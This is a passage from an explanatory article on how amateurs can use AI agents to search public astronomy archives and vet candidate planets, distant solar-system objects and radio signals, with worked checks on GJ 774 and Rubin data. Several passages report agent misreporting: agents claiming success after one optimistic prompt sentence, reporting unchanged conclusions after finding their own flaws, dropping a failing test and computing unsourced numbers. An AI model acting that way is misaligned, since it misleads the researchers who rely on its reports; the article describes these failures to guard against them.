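The instructions also affected the results. At one extreme, they described the hypothesis as implausible, and at the other, they encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two, depending on the data set. Rejecting the faulty runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Just calling the hypothesis plausible had a modest effect, whereas with Liu's simulated investment returns, one optimistic sentence made agents claim success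 much more often.

Even trivial choices can change a result. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), different ways of sorting tied records changed which ones counted as first occurrences. Listing all such choices in advance is hard. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses didn't fit the researchers' own list of categories. The full session record is therefore more useful than a form for the agent to fill in.

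For a planet search, an amateur could run the same request in ten sessions with no shared memory, then count the sessions in which each candidate appears. Choosing the best of the ten reports would bring back the problem of selective reporting. It is safer to set a rule beforehand, such as keeping only candidates found in at least eight runs, and to apply the same rule to ten runs on null data. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since a candidate found in seven of them could have a true detection rate from about 40 to 89 percent.

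If most runs miss a candidate, its detection depends on particular choices. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten runs use the same data.

### Trace every number to its source

The tests so far measure the search, but the agent could still report a number that the search never produced. Zhou's pipeline guards against this by accepting a number only if it appears in the saved output of an approved analysis tool or in the user's request, or if the report says where it appears in a cited paper. It doesn't accept numbers that an agent worked out in a side calculation or results from artificial data. If a number has no accepted source, the pipeline sends the report back to the agent.

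The rule worked in a test where Zhou replaced several of the models with weaker ones and again had the team reproduce the 14 published measurements of Cygnus X-1. In all three runs, the weaker team recovered 12 and reported the other two as not measured. In one run, an agent had calculated the missing values without an approved tool, so the final report left them out.

The approved tools can still be wrong, so a new tool that passes the automatic checks must also pass a code review by a model from a different company. The reviewer caught 46 of the 47 planted defects that the automatic checks had missed. But it also rejected 40 of 69 changes without planted defects, mostly because it judged their tests inadequate.

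The reviewer's approval is far more informative than its rejection. It approved 42 percent of the good changes and 2 percent of the bad ones that reached it, so an approval raises the odds that a tool is sound about 20-fold, while a rejection lowers them by a factor of only about 1.7. The factor of 20 is uncertain because it is based on one missed defect. Still, this reviewer did far better than the models that judged astronomy answers, perhaps because it could read the code and compare it with a written specification.

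The source check confirms that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, but not that the agent took it from the right place. It also doesn't compare numbers from papers with the papers themselves. Zhou points out that a number can be wrong even when its source is known.

An amateur can do a simple version by hand by asking the agent to name the file and line behind each number in its summary, then opening a few of the files. The period, the depth, the score and the number of stars searched are good numbers to start with.

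### Ask the agent to prove itself wrong

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it takes time they could spend on the next paper. An agent can run an extra check almost as easily as it can produce an extra argument in favour. Fa and Culjak therefore want every claim from an agent's data analysis to come with the best attempt to refute it.

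Two agents that analyzed the same American health survey illustrate the problem. The first, asked for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, found a link with a p-value of 0.0006. The second, asked to find no link, got a p-value of 0.855.

The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that each extra unit of vitamin D lowers the depression score by 0.0045 points. The second agent's 95 percent range ran from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect a link that small, so it didn't refute the first result.

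An agent told to refute a planet could appear to succeed by flattening the light curve until any dip disappeared. To guard against this, an amateur can add a artificial transit with the candidate's depth and duration to a similar star's light curve, then run the same refutation on it. If the agent also rejects the artificial planet, its refutation is not evidence against the candidate.

Before the refutation begins, the amateur should also decide which failed checks will remove a candidate, and not leave that to the agent. Zhou cites *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, in which the most common failure was that agents found a flaw in their own work and reported the same conclusion anyway. This happened in 82.5 percent of the analyses.

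Fa and Culjak acknowledge that analysing the same scientific data again may only produce more explanations that fit, whereas running a program that an agent has written can show that it is wrong. They discuss POPPER, an agent system that designs a series of attempts to refute a hypothesis and controls the overall rate of false positives. It performed about as well as experts in bioinformatics and took much less time, but it too works only with existing data. Fa and Culjak's solution is to run new experiments. Since astronomers can't experiment on a distant star, they can make new observations of it instead.

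### Commit before the data exist

Ordinary preregistration works only if researchers commit to their plan before the data exist. With a public archive, anyone can run the search first, find a candidate and then register a plan that is certain to succeed. A dated plan still helps amateurs avoid fooling themselves, but it can't prove to others that they wrote it before searching the data.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* offers a partial solution to p-hacking in studies that use a model to label text. Researchers register their plan before the model they will use is released. In two tasks with no true effect, about 73 percent of the set-ups that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next. In a preregistered trial with a new model, six of seven such set-ups did not produce one.

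This would help less in a planet search. The false results in those other tasks came from how a particular model responded to a particular prompt, but a false planet often comes from a pattern in the light curve, which another model can also find.

New observations avoid this problem, and Rabtsevich's published transit times are in effect a preregistration. A good prediction also includes the expected depth and the result that would count as failure.

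If a candidate scores 9 sigma in four equally good sectors combined, one new sector should give about 9/√4, or 4.5 sigma. That would be too weak for a blind search, but here the amateur has only one period and one set of times to test. The amateur could set the pass mark at 3 sigma, which Gaussian noise reaches about once in 740 tries. A real planet of the expected strength would pass about 93 percent of the time. Passing would therefore raise the odds of a repeating signal over random noise about 700-fold, and failing would lower them about 15-fold.

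Those figures are slightly optimistic, because a search tends to pick out signals that noise has made look stronger than they are. They also compare the candidate only with random noise, not with eclipsing binaries or repeating artefacts.

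## Which checks tell a planet from an imitation in a light curve?

A dip that repeats on schedule in new observations is probably not random noise, but it often isn't caused by a planet either. Wanderers, a volunteer project that plans to let people's AI agents vet TESS signals, had searched 1,998 stars by the end of November 2026. It found 23 strong repeating signals and ruled out all of them. A professional search called COUNTESS found 38 new signals, 28 of which were false positives (Cowing 2026, *COUNTESS I*).

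An amateur can expose many imitations with public data before anyone needs a telescope. Tripp's candidate is a good example because the agent ran nearly all the standard checks and published the results, including the unfavorable ones. The target, GJ 774, is a pair of small red stars about 42 light-years away. The brighter star, A, seems to dim by 365 ± 32 ppm for 1.28 hours every 4.225 days. In the held-out 2026 data, the dip was 304 ± 43 ppm deep. When the agent scrambled the timing of those data 100,000 times, the deepest dip was 264 ppm.

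The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to costliest. "Folded" means cut into pieces one period long and stacked.

| Check | Imitation it exposes | What to ask the agent to plot | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | A known planet or binary, or light leaking from one | The dip times beside those of known objects with a related period | No object shares both the period and the timing |
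| Light curve before trend removal | Glitches, scattered light, dips made by the filter | Brightness and background light over time, with dips, gaps and spacecraft events marked | The dips don't line up with the marks |
| Other stars | An artefact that affects much of the image | The average brightness of about 100 nearby stars, folded on the same period | A flat line |
| Alternate dips | Two similar stars eclipsing each other | Odd-numbered and even-numbered dips side by side, with error bars | Equal depths |
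| Rest of the orbit | Two unlike stars eclipsing each other | The whole folded orbit | No second dip |
| Duration and size | A giant star, or an orbiting object too big to be a planet | The measured duration beside the longest one possible | A duration within the limit and a radius below about two Jupiters |
| Position in the pixels | A neighbouring star that dims | The image outside the dips minus the image during them, with catalogued stars marked | The missing light is centred on the target |

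An agent can make most of these plots with existing software. Examples include LEO-vetter, the sorting program by Kunimoto and colleagues, and exoVetter, a Python package that Cowing (2026) describes in *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars*. Using existing software is safer than letting the agent write its own, but it can still fail. One part of exoVetter returned physically impossible values for GJ 774, and the agent left that test out.

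### Known objects and multiples of their periods

The agent should first look up the star. It should then compare the dips with those of known planets, candidates and eclipsing binaries over several degrees of sky, because reflections inside a telescope can carry a bright star's light far from its position.

The comparison has to include simple multiples and fractions of each known period. A binary with an 8.45-day orbit and two nearly equal eclipses per orbit produces a dip every 4.225 days. Search programs also sometimes return twice or three times the right period.

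Tripp's agent compared the signal with 2,160 variable stars, eclipsing binaries and candidates, and found no match. Comparing periods alone produces too many chance matches. If the objects' periods are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from half a day to 50 days, and the agent accepts a match within 0.1 percent at any of five multiples, about five objects would match by luck. Requiring the dips to coincide to within an hour as well reduces the expected number to about 0.1.

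It also checked whether the true period was half or a third of 4.225 days. Either would have produced extra dips between the ones it found, and there were none.

A catalogue search that finds no match can't rule out a binary that nobody has listed, and it doesn't prove that the signal is new to professionals. The official TESS pipeline flagged this signal in a June 2026 release, and Tripp's paper notes that nobody outside the TESS team can tell whether the team has already reviewed it.

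### The light curve before trend removal

A filter that removes slow trends can also turn a sharp jump or the edge of a data gap into a dip that looks like a transit. The unfiltered light curve shows whether the dip was there before filtering. TESS data also have regular disturbances. The image shakes briefly when the spacecraft fires thrusters to slow the wheels that keep it pointed, and scattered sunlight raises the background for hours at a time.

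No thruster firing fell within 2.3 hours of a transit of GJ 774. One of the 2026 transits coincided with a burst of scattered light, and the agent excluded it after looking at the data. Excluding data after seeing it is a warning sign, because an analyst can drop whatever is inconvenient. Here, though, keeping the transit would have helped the candidate by raising the 2026 depth from 304 to 342 ppm. Removing 11 transits that carried any kind of warning made the average dip slightly deeper.

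A dip of 365 ppm is too shallow to see by eye in an unfiltered light curve, so the amateur should also ask for a plot of the depth of every transit with its error bar. This plot shows whether the dip repeats or comes from a single glitch. For GJ 774, 41 of the 42 usable transits showed some dimming, whereas noise alone would produce apparent dimming in about half. Without the ten strongest transits, the average depth was still 301 ppm.

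The next check is whether neighbouring stars dim at the same time, because an artefact that affects the whole camera will dim many stars at once. The agent averaged 120 other stars within 2 degrees of GJ 774 and found no dimming at the transit times (−0.02 ± 0.04 times the noise). This check can't detect a fault confined to a few pixels, but observations from several years help with that, since the star usually falls on different pixels each time.

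### Two stars eclipsing each other

When we see a pair of stars' orbit edge-on, each star eclipses the other once per orbit. If the stars are nearly alike, the search program usually reports half the true period, so the odd-numbered dips are eclipses of one star and the even-numbered dips of the other. On a circular orbit both eclipses hide the same area, but the hotter star gives off more light per unit of area, roughly in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so its eclipse is deeper. With stars at 6,000 and 5,700 kelvins, one dip is about 19 percent shallower than the other.

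The odd and even dips of GJ 774 are 353 ± 39 and 359 ± 42 ppm deep. The error bars allow the true depths to differ by about 115 ppm, a third of the depth. Two stars eclipsing each other would therefore also pass this odd-even check if their temperatures were within about 8 percent of each other.

If the second star is much cooler, its eclipse is shallow and the program finds the right period. The eclipse then appears as a small dip between the main ones, halfway if the orbit is circular. For GJ 774, the agent measured −20 ± 27 ppm at the halfway point, so it detected no dip there and put an upper limit of 40 ppm on the depth. The deepest feature anywhere in the middle part of the orbit was 78 ppm, or 2.4 sigma, which is not unusual when a program tries many positions.

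A second dip doesn't always rule out a planet, because a very hot giant planet glows and reflects enough light for a dip to show when it passes behind its star. A planet the size of Tripp's would reflect less than 1 ppm of the star's light, so in this case a visible second dip would have been evidence against a planet.

Public measurements of the star's motion can also test this idea. A companion star on a 4.2-day orbit would swing A back and forth at 17 kilometres per second or more. Measurements by the Gaia space telescope show that this motion is at most 1.4 kilometres per second, which excludes such a companion far more firmly than the comparison of odd and even dips does.

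These checks don't rule out a binary whose light mixes with the target's, or a companion too cool to produce a second dip. Brown dwarfs, which are heavier than planets but too light to shine like stars, are about as wide as Jupiter, so astronomers can't distinguish one from a giant planet by its light curve alone and must measure its mass.

### How long the dip lasts and how big the planet is

A planet on a circular orbit takes longest to cross its star when it passes over the middle. That longest duration is roughly

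13 hours × (period in years)^(1/3) ÷ (star's density / Sun's density)^(1/3)

GJ 774 A is about seven times as dense as the Sun, so a planet that orbits it every 4.225 days can take up to about 1.5 hours to cross it. The measured 1.28 hours fits a planet that crosses somewhat off-centre. For the same orbital period, the limit would be about 2.9 hours for the Sun and more than a day for a giant star a thousandth as dense as the Sun. If a dip attributed to a small star's planet lasts far too long, it probably comes from a different star, or the catalogue has the wrong size for the star.

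Star B is denser than star A, and its duration limit is about 1.2 hours. That is also close enough to the measured duration that the duration doesn't show which star is dimming.

The depth formula, turned around, gives the planet's size:

R_planet = R_star × √depth

Star A is 0.372 times as wide as the Sun, or 40.6 times as wide as the Earth. The dip's depth is 0.000365, and its square root, 0.0191, is the planet's width as a fraction of the star's. That makes the planet 0.78 times as wide as the Earth. The agent's full model gives 0.73, because stars are brighter in the middle of the disc and a planet there blocks more light than it would if the disc were evenly bright. The paper uses 0.70 ± 0.06 to allow for the shallower dips in some versions of the data.

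Most mistakes in this calculation come from its inputs. If the star's radius is 10 percent too small in the catalogue, the planet's will be too. Light from other stars makes the dip shallower and the planet seem smaller. Only about 75 percent of the light in the official measurement of the pair comes from A, so without a correction its planet would come out 13 percent too small. Even the sizes of confirmed planets can need rechecking, and *Hundreds of TESS exoplanets might be larger than we thought* (2025) rechecked a sample of 346.

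A small radius is weak evidence of a planet, because the estimate assumes that the target is the star that dims. When the agent allowed for an unknown amount of light from other sources, an object 2 percent as wide as its star and one 32 percent as wide fit the shape of the GJ 774 dip almost equally well.

### A faint neighbour that dims a lot

A TESS pixel covers about 21 arcseconds of sky, often enough for several stars, and the telescope records their light together. The dip it sees is

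observed depth = neighbour's share of the light × depth of the neighbour's own dip

If a faint neighbour supplies 1 percent of the light and dims by 5 percent, the total light falls by 0.05 percent, or 500 ppm. An observer who attributed this dip to a bright star the size of the Sun would infer a planet 2.4 times as wide as the Earth. The table shows how other neighbours could produce the same 0.05 percent dip.

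| Neighbour's share of the light | Dip needed on the neighbour | Width of the object in front, if the neighbour is as big as the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | About 3.5 Earths |
| 10% | 0.5% | About 7.7 Earths |
| 1% | 5% | About 24 Earths, or 2.2 Jupiters |
| 0.1% | 50% | A star |
| Less than 0.05% | More than 100% | Impossible |

The last row limits how many neighbours the agent has to check. No star can lose more than all of its light, so for a 0.05 percent dip the agent can ignore any neighbour more than 2,000 times fainter than the total, but it should list all the others. The blend passes most of the earlier tests because the dips repeat on time, only one star in the area seems affected, and the odd and even depths may differ by less than the noise.

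The *LCO Key project TSC2 poster*, from a group that follows up TESS candidates with ground-based telescopes, describes a shallow dip that turned out to be a deep eclipse of a faint star nearby.

The agent can find the source of the dips without a new telescope by subtracting the average image during the dips from the average image just before and after them. Steady stars cancel out, and the star that dimmed remains as a bright spot. In an example from Planet Patrol, a project on the volunteer site Zooniverse, the spot would have been in the centre of the image if the target had dimmed, but it was on a star near the lower right corner.

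The position of the spot needs an error bar. *Five TESS Eclipses of TIC 31065777 at a 40.5717 day Period* (Barrientos, 2026) measures the position with two different models of how TESS spreads out a star's light, and compares it with a limit of 0.2 pixels, or about 4 arcseconds. The test usually can't distinguish two stars closer together than that. Noise can also leave no clear spot, which makes the test inconclusive.

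A simpler plot shows the dip's depth against the size of the aperture, the group of pixels whose light the program adds up. If the dip gets deeper as the aperture grows, some of the missing light probably comes from a source other than the target.

### Which star of GJ 774 is dimming?

The two stars of GJ 774 are 17.6 arcseconds apart, or 0.85 pixels, so their images overlap heavily. The official pipeline placed the source of the dimming 10.8 arcseconds from star A, a position inconsistent with both stars, and the measurement's quality score was too low to trust.

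The agent's best argument uses brightness instead. B is about a third as bright as A, so the light missing from a 365 ppm dip in A would be a 1,089 ppm dip in B. The agent fitted both stars in every image to get a separate light curve for each:

| Data | Dip in A's light (ppm) | Dip in B's light (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if A dims | 365 | 0 |
| Expected if B dims | 0 | 1,089 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 395 ± 69 | −28 ± 186 |
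| 2026 | 130 ± 75 | 260 ± 149 |
| All years | 281 ± 50 | 109 ± 115 |

The earlier data fit star A well as the source of the dip. The 2026 data fit neither star well, because A dims too little and B dims far less than it should if it were the source. The aperture plot shows the same change. In 2023, the dip was about 330 ppm deep in the small, medium and large apertures. In 2026, it was 105, 336 and 375 ppm deep, respectively, which is consistent with some of the missing light coming from off to one side. But the agent didn't calculate how strong that trend should be for two stars so close together.

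The paper gives a probability of 0.59 to 0.97 that the source is at A's position, with 0.97 from the agent's preferred analysis. These figures all assume that the light is missing from either A's position or B's. When the agent let the position vary, one model of the star images put the source almost halfway between the two, where old photographs show no star bright enough. The other model, which fits the images better, matches A's position over all the years but not in 2026. An instrumental effect in the 2026 images may partly explain the mismatch, and I would not rely much on the 0.97 until someone finds the cause.

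Those old photographs provided one of the better checks. GJ 774 moves across the sky by 0.86 arcseconds a year, so pictures from 1979 to 1995 show what lies behind its present position. A background star would have to be of magnitude 17.8 or brighter to produce the dip, even if it vanished completely. The photographs would show stars as faint as magnitude 18.5, and there are none at that position. This check doesn't work for most stars because they move much more slowly.

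The agent also found a mislabeled image in the archive. It was the only sharp telescope image listed under A, and would have been used to rule out a close companion, but the telescope had been pointed at B. An agent that trusted the label would have reported that A passed this check without a sharp image of A.

### What TRICERATOPS and ExoMiner++ calculate

After these checks, astronomers often run TRICERATOPS on the signal. For each possible explanation, or scenario, it generates many possible systems, measures how well their dips fit the folded light curve, and multiplies the average fit by how common such systems are:

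probability of a scenario = (how common it is × how well it fits) / (sum of the same product over all scenarios)

For GJ 774 it gave these results:

| Scenario | Probability | Counted as a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Planet around A | 0.526 | No |
| Planet around A, with light from a background star mixed in | 0.164 | No |
| Planet around A, which also has an unseen companion star | 0.049 | No |
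| Planet around an unseen companion of A | 0.043 | Yes |
| Planet around B | 0.214 | Yes |
| Any eclipsing binary | 0.005 | Yes |

The last three rows add up to 0.26, which is too high for validation, although a planet around B would be a real planet catalogued under the wrong star. Validation also requires neighbouring stars to contribute less than 0.001, and B alone contributes 0.214.

The result depends partly on assumptions about how common each kind of system is. When the agent raised or lowered the assumed frequencies of the scenario classes by up to a factor of three, the total ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. Combining the program's output with the pixel evidence for A lowered it to about 0.06 to 0.08 in the preferred analysis. That is still too high for validation, and the paper doesn't use the figure to claim it.

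TRICERATOPS leaves out some astrophysical causes as well as instrumental ones. For example, it has no scenario for an eclipsing pair orbiting B. The agent simulated this scenario separately and put its probability below one in 10 million. An amateur's agent may well miss such a gap, so it is worth asking which scenarios the program left out.

Few candidates pass statistical validation. In 2021, Giacalone and colleagues used TRICERATOPS, a tool they developed, to examine 384 TESS candidates and validated 12, according to a paper title listed in the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-1774 Overview*.

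ExoMiner++ is a neural network trained on Kepler and TESS signals that astronomers had already labelled. It scores how closely a new signal resembles the labelled planets. It uses additional diagnostic inputs alongside the folded light curve, according to a summary in Astrobiology's *TESS objects of interest*. These inputs serve much the same purpose as the plots above. Its predecessor validated 370 Kepler planets, according to Astrobiology's *ExoMiner NASA AI model that found 370 exoplanets* (2026).

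Relying on the network's score means assuming that its training labels are right and that the new signal comes from similar data. The network was built for TESS's two-minute measurements and the official pipeline's diagnostics, so its score for a light curve the agent made itself could mean very little. A high score is also weaker evidence of a planet if planets are much rarer among the signals left over in an archive than in the training set.

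ExoMiner++ can't be used as a second check on the GJ 774 signal. Tripp's agent began by discarding every signal on ExoMiner++'s published lists, and the paper reports no ExoMiner++ score for the star. The star's absence from those lists could mean that the network rejected the signal or that it never evaluated it.

### Submitting a candidate

People usually share TESS candidates on ExoFOP, a website that Caltech runs for NASA. Volunteers and outside astronomers could post "community candidates" there, and the TESS team promoted the best to its official list. In the first three years, 168 of more than 4,300 official candidates started this way, according to *Results from the Evaluation of Community TOIs*. Some came from stars too faint for the official vetting, and others were single transits that searches for repeating dips had rejected.

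The rules have become much stricter. Since August 19, 2026, ExoFOP has accepted community candidates only after publication in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Tripp's paper. An amateur now has to do things in this order:

1. Search ExoFOP and the published catalogues again, because someone may have listed the signal in the meantime.
2. Write a paper with the period, a transit time, the depth and the duration, each with its uncertainty, and with the results of every check, including failures.
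3. Release the light curves and the code, and get the paper through peer review.
4. Upload the candidate to ExoFOP. This required an account when an archive saved the *ExoFOP TESS* home page in December 2020, and presumably still does.

The second step includes disclosing how the agent was used. The acknowledgements in Tripp's paper describe the agent's role, including that it wrote simulated referee reports to find weak points and wrote both versions of the calculations it cross-checked. Those checks are less independent as a result. The paper doesn't name the underlying language models because Hark doesn't disclose them to its users.

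Journals are starting to require statements about AI use. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) journals announced that every new submission would need one from late 2026. Their guidelines cover AI use in preparing a manuscript, including its text, code and figures, but not AI use in research more broadly. If an agent did the search and a person wrote the paper, the paper should still disclose the agent's search, since a referee would want to know who chose the tests.

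Candidates found by volunteers are sometimes confirmed as planets. Two volunteer groups, the Visual Survey Group and Planet Hunters, spotted a single transit of TOI-6692 and posted it as a community candidate. Bieryla (2026) reports in *TOI-6692b* that professionals then measured the star's motion and found a giant planet on an elongated orbit. Its period is 130 days, which the volunteers could not have determined from one transit.

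### What follow-up adds and why telescope time is short

Some checks require follow-up observations because the TESS data aren't enough. A ground-based telescope with sharper images can show which star dims. A few spectra can show that the star is a binary, and a high-resolution image can reveal a close companion. Many precise spectra taken over months can give the candidate's mass.

For GJ 774, the first of these would help most. According to Tripp's paper, if B is the source, a 1-metre telescope, which separates the two stars easily, would detect the dip at about 3 sigma in a single transit. A few transits would settle whether B is the source. Detecting the much shallower dip in A would take about ten transits. TESS should observe the pair again in February and March 2027, with seven more transits expected, but its pixels are too large to separate the two stars.

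A working group of astronomers, TFOP WG, coordinates most of this work for TESS. One goal in its charter, *TFOPWG CharterV16*, is to avoid wasteful duplication, because resources are limited. The group asks applicants which instruments they can use and for how long (*Apply to Join TFOP*). Membership is meant for people who can contribute observations, so having a candidate isn't enough. Rabtsevich instead got new data on TIC 4206066 by asking the TESS team directly.

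Hardegree-Ullman told Wright that scarce telescope time, faint stars and the number of candidates all make planets hard to confirm. A single project, T16, announced 10,091 candidates in 2026 from the first year of TESS data, according to Eos' *Astronomers find 10000 potential new exoplanets*. At one night each, a dedicated telescope would need almost 28 years to observe them all. Agents can easily add to this list, but Hardegree-Ullman said that AI tools "won't necessarily be helpful in the process of confirming planets".

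Amateurs with small telescopes can shorten the queue of candidates. In the blending example, a backyard telescope probably couldn't detect the 0.05 percent dip in the bright star, but it could detect a 5 percent dip in the faint neighbour if it can separate the two stars and the neighbour isn't too faint. If the neighbour dims at the predicted time, amateurs have ruled out a false planet in one evening.

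## What are the equivalent checks for moving objects, radio signals and gravitational waves?

Just as a planet's transits have to repeat on schedule and come from one star, a distant object has to follow an orbit. A radio signal from a star has to come from the star's direction, and a gravitational wave has to reach detectors thousands of kilometres apart within about a hundredth of a second. Researchers can deliberately break each requirement and run the same search again, knowing that almost everything it then finds is false.

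### Unrelated dots that fit one orbit

An object beyond Neptune moves only a few arcseconds per hour, so in a single image it looks like a faint star. To recognise it, a program has to link detections from several nights into one orbit.

Many of the dots were probably left by satellites. In *How does the Solar System Pipeline handle a very fast same-visit object*, a user of the Rubin Observatory's forum describes tens of thousands of observations that form straight lines within single exposures. Other dots belong to known asteroids that Rubin's software didn't match at the time. In *Independent MVP for associating unlinked alerts with known SSO orbits*, Anton reports matching more than 250,000 such detections to known orbits. The program tentatively matched two dots to a comet that should have been far too faint for Rubin to see, but they were a temporary brightening in a background galaxy.

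Even when every detection is real, software can wrongly link them as a single object. In June 2026, *Potential Interstellar Visitor Found in April-May 2026 LSST Data*, by independent researcher Domino Valdano, reported a possible fourth known visitor from outside the solar system. Nine detections on three nights over 43 days fit a single orbit with an average error of 0.22 arcseconds. Ari Heinze, who wrote the linking software Valdano used, replied that the object was almost certainly not real. Rubin's team had found hundreds of "interstellar" links that looked just as good.

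The close fit was weak evidence because three nights supply only six precise coordinates, and an orbit has six adjustable numbers to match them. The motion within each night adds some information, but it is imprecise when the images are minutes apart. A program can therefore fit an orbit, though often a strange one, to many sets of unrelated dots. Heinze's team prefers at least four nights for an ordinary object and would want four or five for an interstellar one.

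Valdano found the candidate convincing partly because it was the only good fit in the data, but a large search can easily produce one good fit by chance. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent using the same software could make the same mistake.

### Shifting the nights apart

Researchers can estimate how often unrelated detections line up on an orbit by chance. They shift all of a night's detections sideways by the same small amount, using a different amount for each night. A real object's detections then no longer lie on one orbit, but unrelated detections still line up about as often as before.

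Cerati (2026), in *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data*, did this with Rubin's public alerts, running the whole search on three versions shifted by 20 to 60 arcseconds in each direction. Gioele Cerati, an independent researcher in Italy, used the agent Claude Code to help write the code, analyses and text, and reports having read all of the code.

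| | Ordinary fields | The 65 fields with the most detections |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the real data | 118 | 992 |
| Of these, matched to known objects | 100 | 8 |
| Average number of links in shifted data | 13 | 936 |

In the ordinary fields, 18 links are left after removing the known objects. Chance would produce about 13, so the count is weak evidence of new objects. But three of the 18 have dots on five, six and ten nights, whereas every link in the shifted data has dots on only four. Another five fit their orbits more closely than any shifted link does. Cerati considers these eight probably real.

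In the busiest fields, which include part of the Milky Way's centre, an agent that reported all 992 links as distant objects would be wrong about nearly all of them.

Of the 39 links in the three shifted versions of the ordinary fields, 18 did not fit any orbit bound to the Sun. An object that seems to be leaving the solar system is therefore more likely to be a bad link than a discovery, unless it has been seen on many nights.

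Shifting measures links made purely by chance, but it misses links that combine several dots from a real object with one or two stray ones, as Cerati points out in another paper, *Linking Outer Solar System Objects in Archival DECam Imaging* (2026). That paper lists 273 candidate objects from 14 years of images taken with DECam, a camera on a telescope in Chile. Cerati looked for 189 of them on nights not used to fit their orbits. So far, 41 have appeared on at least two such nights and 25 on one. The 84 newer candidates have not had this test.

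In the same paper, all the linking methods together recovered 36 percent of 931 known objects. They rarely found planted objects in the most crowded fields, so crowding hides real objects as well as creating false ones.

### How Holman's team checked 2026 ED138

On October 13, 2026, Matthew Holman's search of Rubin data linked ten detections on eight nights into the orbit of an unusually large object. Holman at first suspected an error, and *2026 ED138* (Holman, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that followed.

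The team first went back to the images, where all ten detections were strong, at 19 to 163 times the noise. They then measured the same spots on other nights, using 560 exposures at 15 positions. Light appeared only when the object was there, except at two positions that had a known star beside them.

Next, they calculated where 9,003 known objects would have been. The nearest of those beyond Neptune was more than 3 degrees away, about seven times the width of the full Moon.

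The strongest check was to predict where the object would appear in other images. Rubin's catalogues contained five more detections near the predicted track. The team then measured the images directly at the predicted positions and found 16 more. After dropping one doubtful detection, they had 30 detections from 20 nights.

The catalogues had no entry for the object in 24 of the 38 exposures that show it. In most of these, the software had merged the light of neighbouring stars into one large blob and discarded everything inside it. An agent that searched only the catalogues could have concluded that the prediction had failed. For a crowded field, an amateur should ask to see small cut-outs of the images, both where the agent found the object and where it didn't.

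Older DECam images then extended the record back to 2016. The team kept 44 detections on 14 nights and tested them by leaving out one night at a time. An orbit fitted to the remaining data predicted the omitted positions to within about 0.04 arcseconds in each direction. *OGLE Pre-discovery Observations of the Dwarf Planet Candidate 2026 ED138* (2026) reports that other groups have since found the object in TESS images and on 13 photographic plates, the oldest from 1937.

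Holman's team also estimated how many large objects the search had missed. Ten known ones had enough detections in the data for the search to find them, and it found eight. The team couldn't find out why the search missed Orcus, one of the best-known objects of this kind.

The team also used AI models, Claude and Grok, to write and run the analysis, including the archive queries, validation and orbit fits. But the astronomers designed the analysis and verified the code, which an amateur without their training can't easily do.

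### False matches in old images

Finding an object in old images is convincing only if the same search finds made-up objects less often. Cerati tested this while searching the DECam archive for 2,415 objects that Rubin had discovered. For objects with a strong match, Cerati rotated their known positions by 3 or 6 degrees around the sky to create tracks that no real object followed, then searched again.

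Of 3,042 false tracks, 127 (4.2 percent) produced a match that met the standard for a strong match to a real object. The rate was zero where the search had fewer than 30 dots to choose from and 35 percent where it had thousands.

Checking the images removed almost all of this problem. To pass, a match needed a star-like dot at the right place on at least two nights outside the season in which Rubin discovered the object. None of the 127 false matches passed, compared with 550 of the 771 matches for real tracks. Most of the false matches consisted of catalogue entries that didn't correspond to a real point of light. The final list contains 517 objects, and Cerati expects only a few of these identifications to be wrong.

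This control needs only the existing search program and a set of false starting positions, so an amateur's agent can run it in about an afternoon. Wolk's account does not include this control.

### Reporting to the Minor Planet Center

The Minor Planet Center (MPC) collects positions from observers worldwide and works out which ones belong to the same object. A report lists the time, position and brightness of each detection, and a code for the telescope. The current report format is called ADES.

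The MPC usually puts positions it can't link to a known object into the Isolated Tracklet File, according to a Zooniverse project whose volunteers report asteroids. They can stay there until someone finds more detections of the same object. The file held about 9 million observations in November 2026. Nine of the detections that Cerati identified in old images were already in it.

When the orbit is known well enough, the Minor Planet Center (MPC) gives the object a provisional designation, such as 2026 ED138, which means it accepts the detections as one new object. The designation doesn't establish the object's size or classify it as a dwarf planet.

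Amateurs who search public archives have an extra step, because they didn't take the images. The Minor Planet Center has a committee that helps review archival observations and single detections (*Newsletter*, 2025). According to slides by Spoto (2025), all archival submissions need a program code, which a person gets only after experts on the survey have verified them. Cerati had prepared a file of 1,501 archival positions for this route but had not submitted it when the paper came out.

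Before reporting, an amateur should check the positions against known objects, get detections on at least four nights and look at every image. Asking the survey's team first also helps. Valdano regretted posting publicly before asking Heinze, and decided to withdraw the submission.

Professional teams are also selective about what they submit. In Rubin's first public data set, the software produced 5,691 links, which further processing cut to 281 ranked candidates. Nearly all the candidates ranked below about 200th were spurious, according to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026). The team removed known asteroids and a few doubtful cases, then submitted the remaining 93 to the Minor Planet Center, which accepted them all.

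### Radio signals that come from people

Astronomers searching for alien transmitters look for signals only a few hertz wide, because natural sources emit over a much wider range of frequencies. But human technology constantly produces narrow signals too, and a telescope picks up strong ones even when it isn't pointed at their source.

The main check on a radio signal is to alternate the telescope between the target star and a different patch of sky. A typical sequence has six pointings of about five minutes each, in the order on, off, on, off, on, off. A signal from the star should appear in all three "on" pointings and none of the "off" ones. Interference from a nearby transmitter usually appears in both kinds.

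Interference that switches on and off can still pass by luck. If a transmitter is equally likely to be on or off in each of the six pointings, independently of the others, it has a 1 in 64 (2⁶) chance of matching the sequence. A search with a million such signals would have more than 15,000 false candidates. An amateur can estimate the number by swapping the on-star and off-star labels and counting the signals that appear only when the telescope points away from the star, since those can't come from it.

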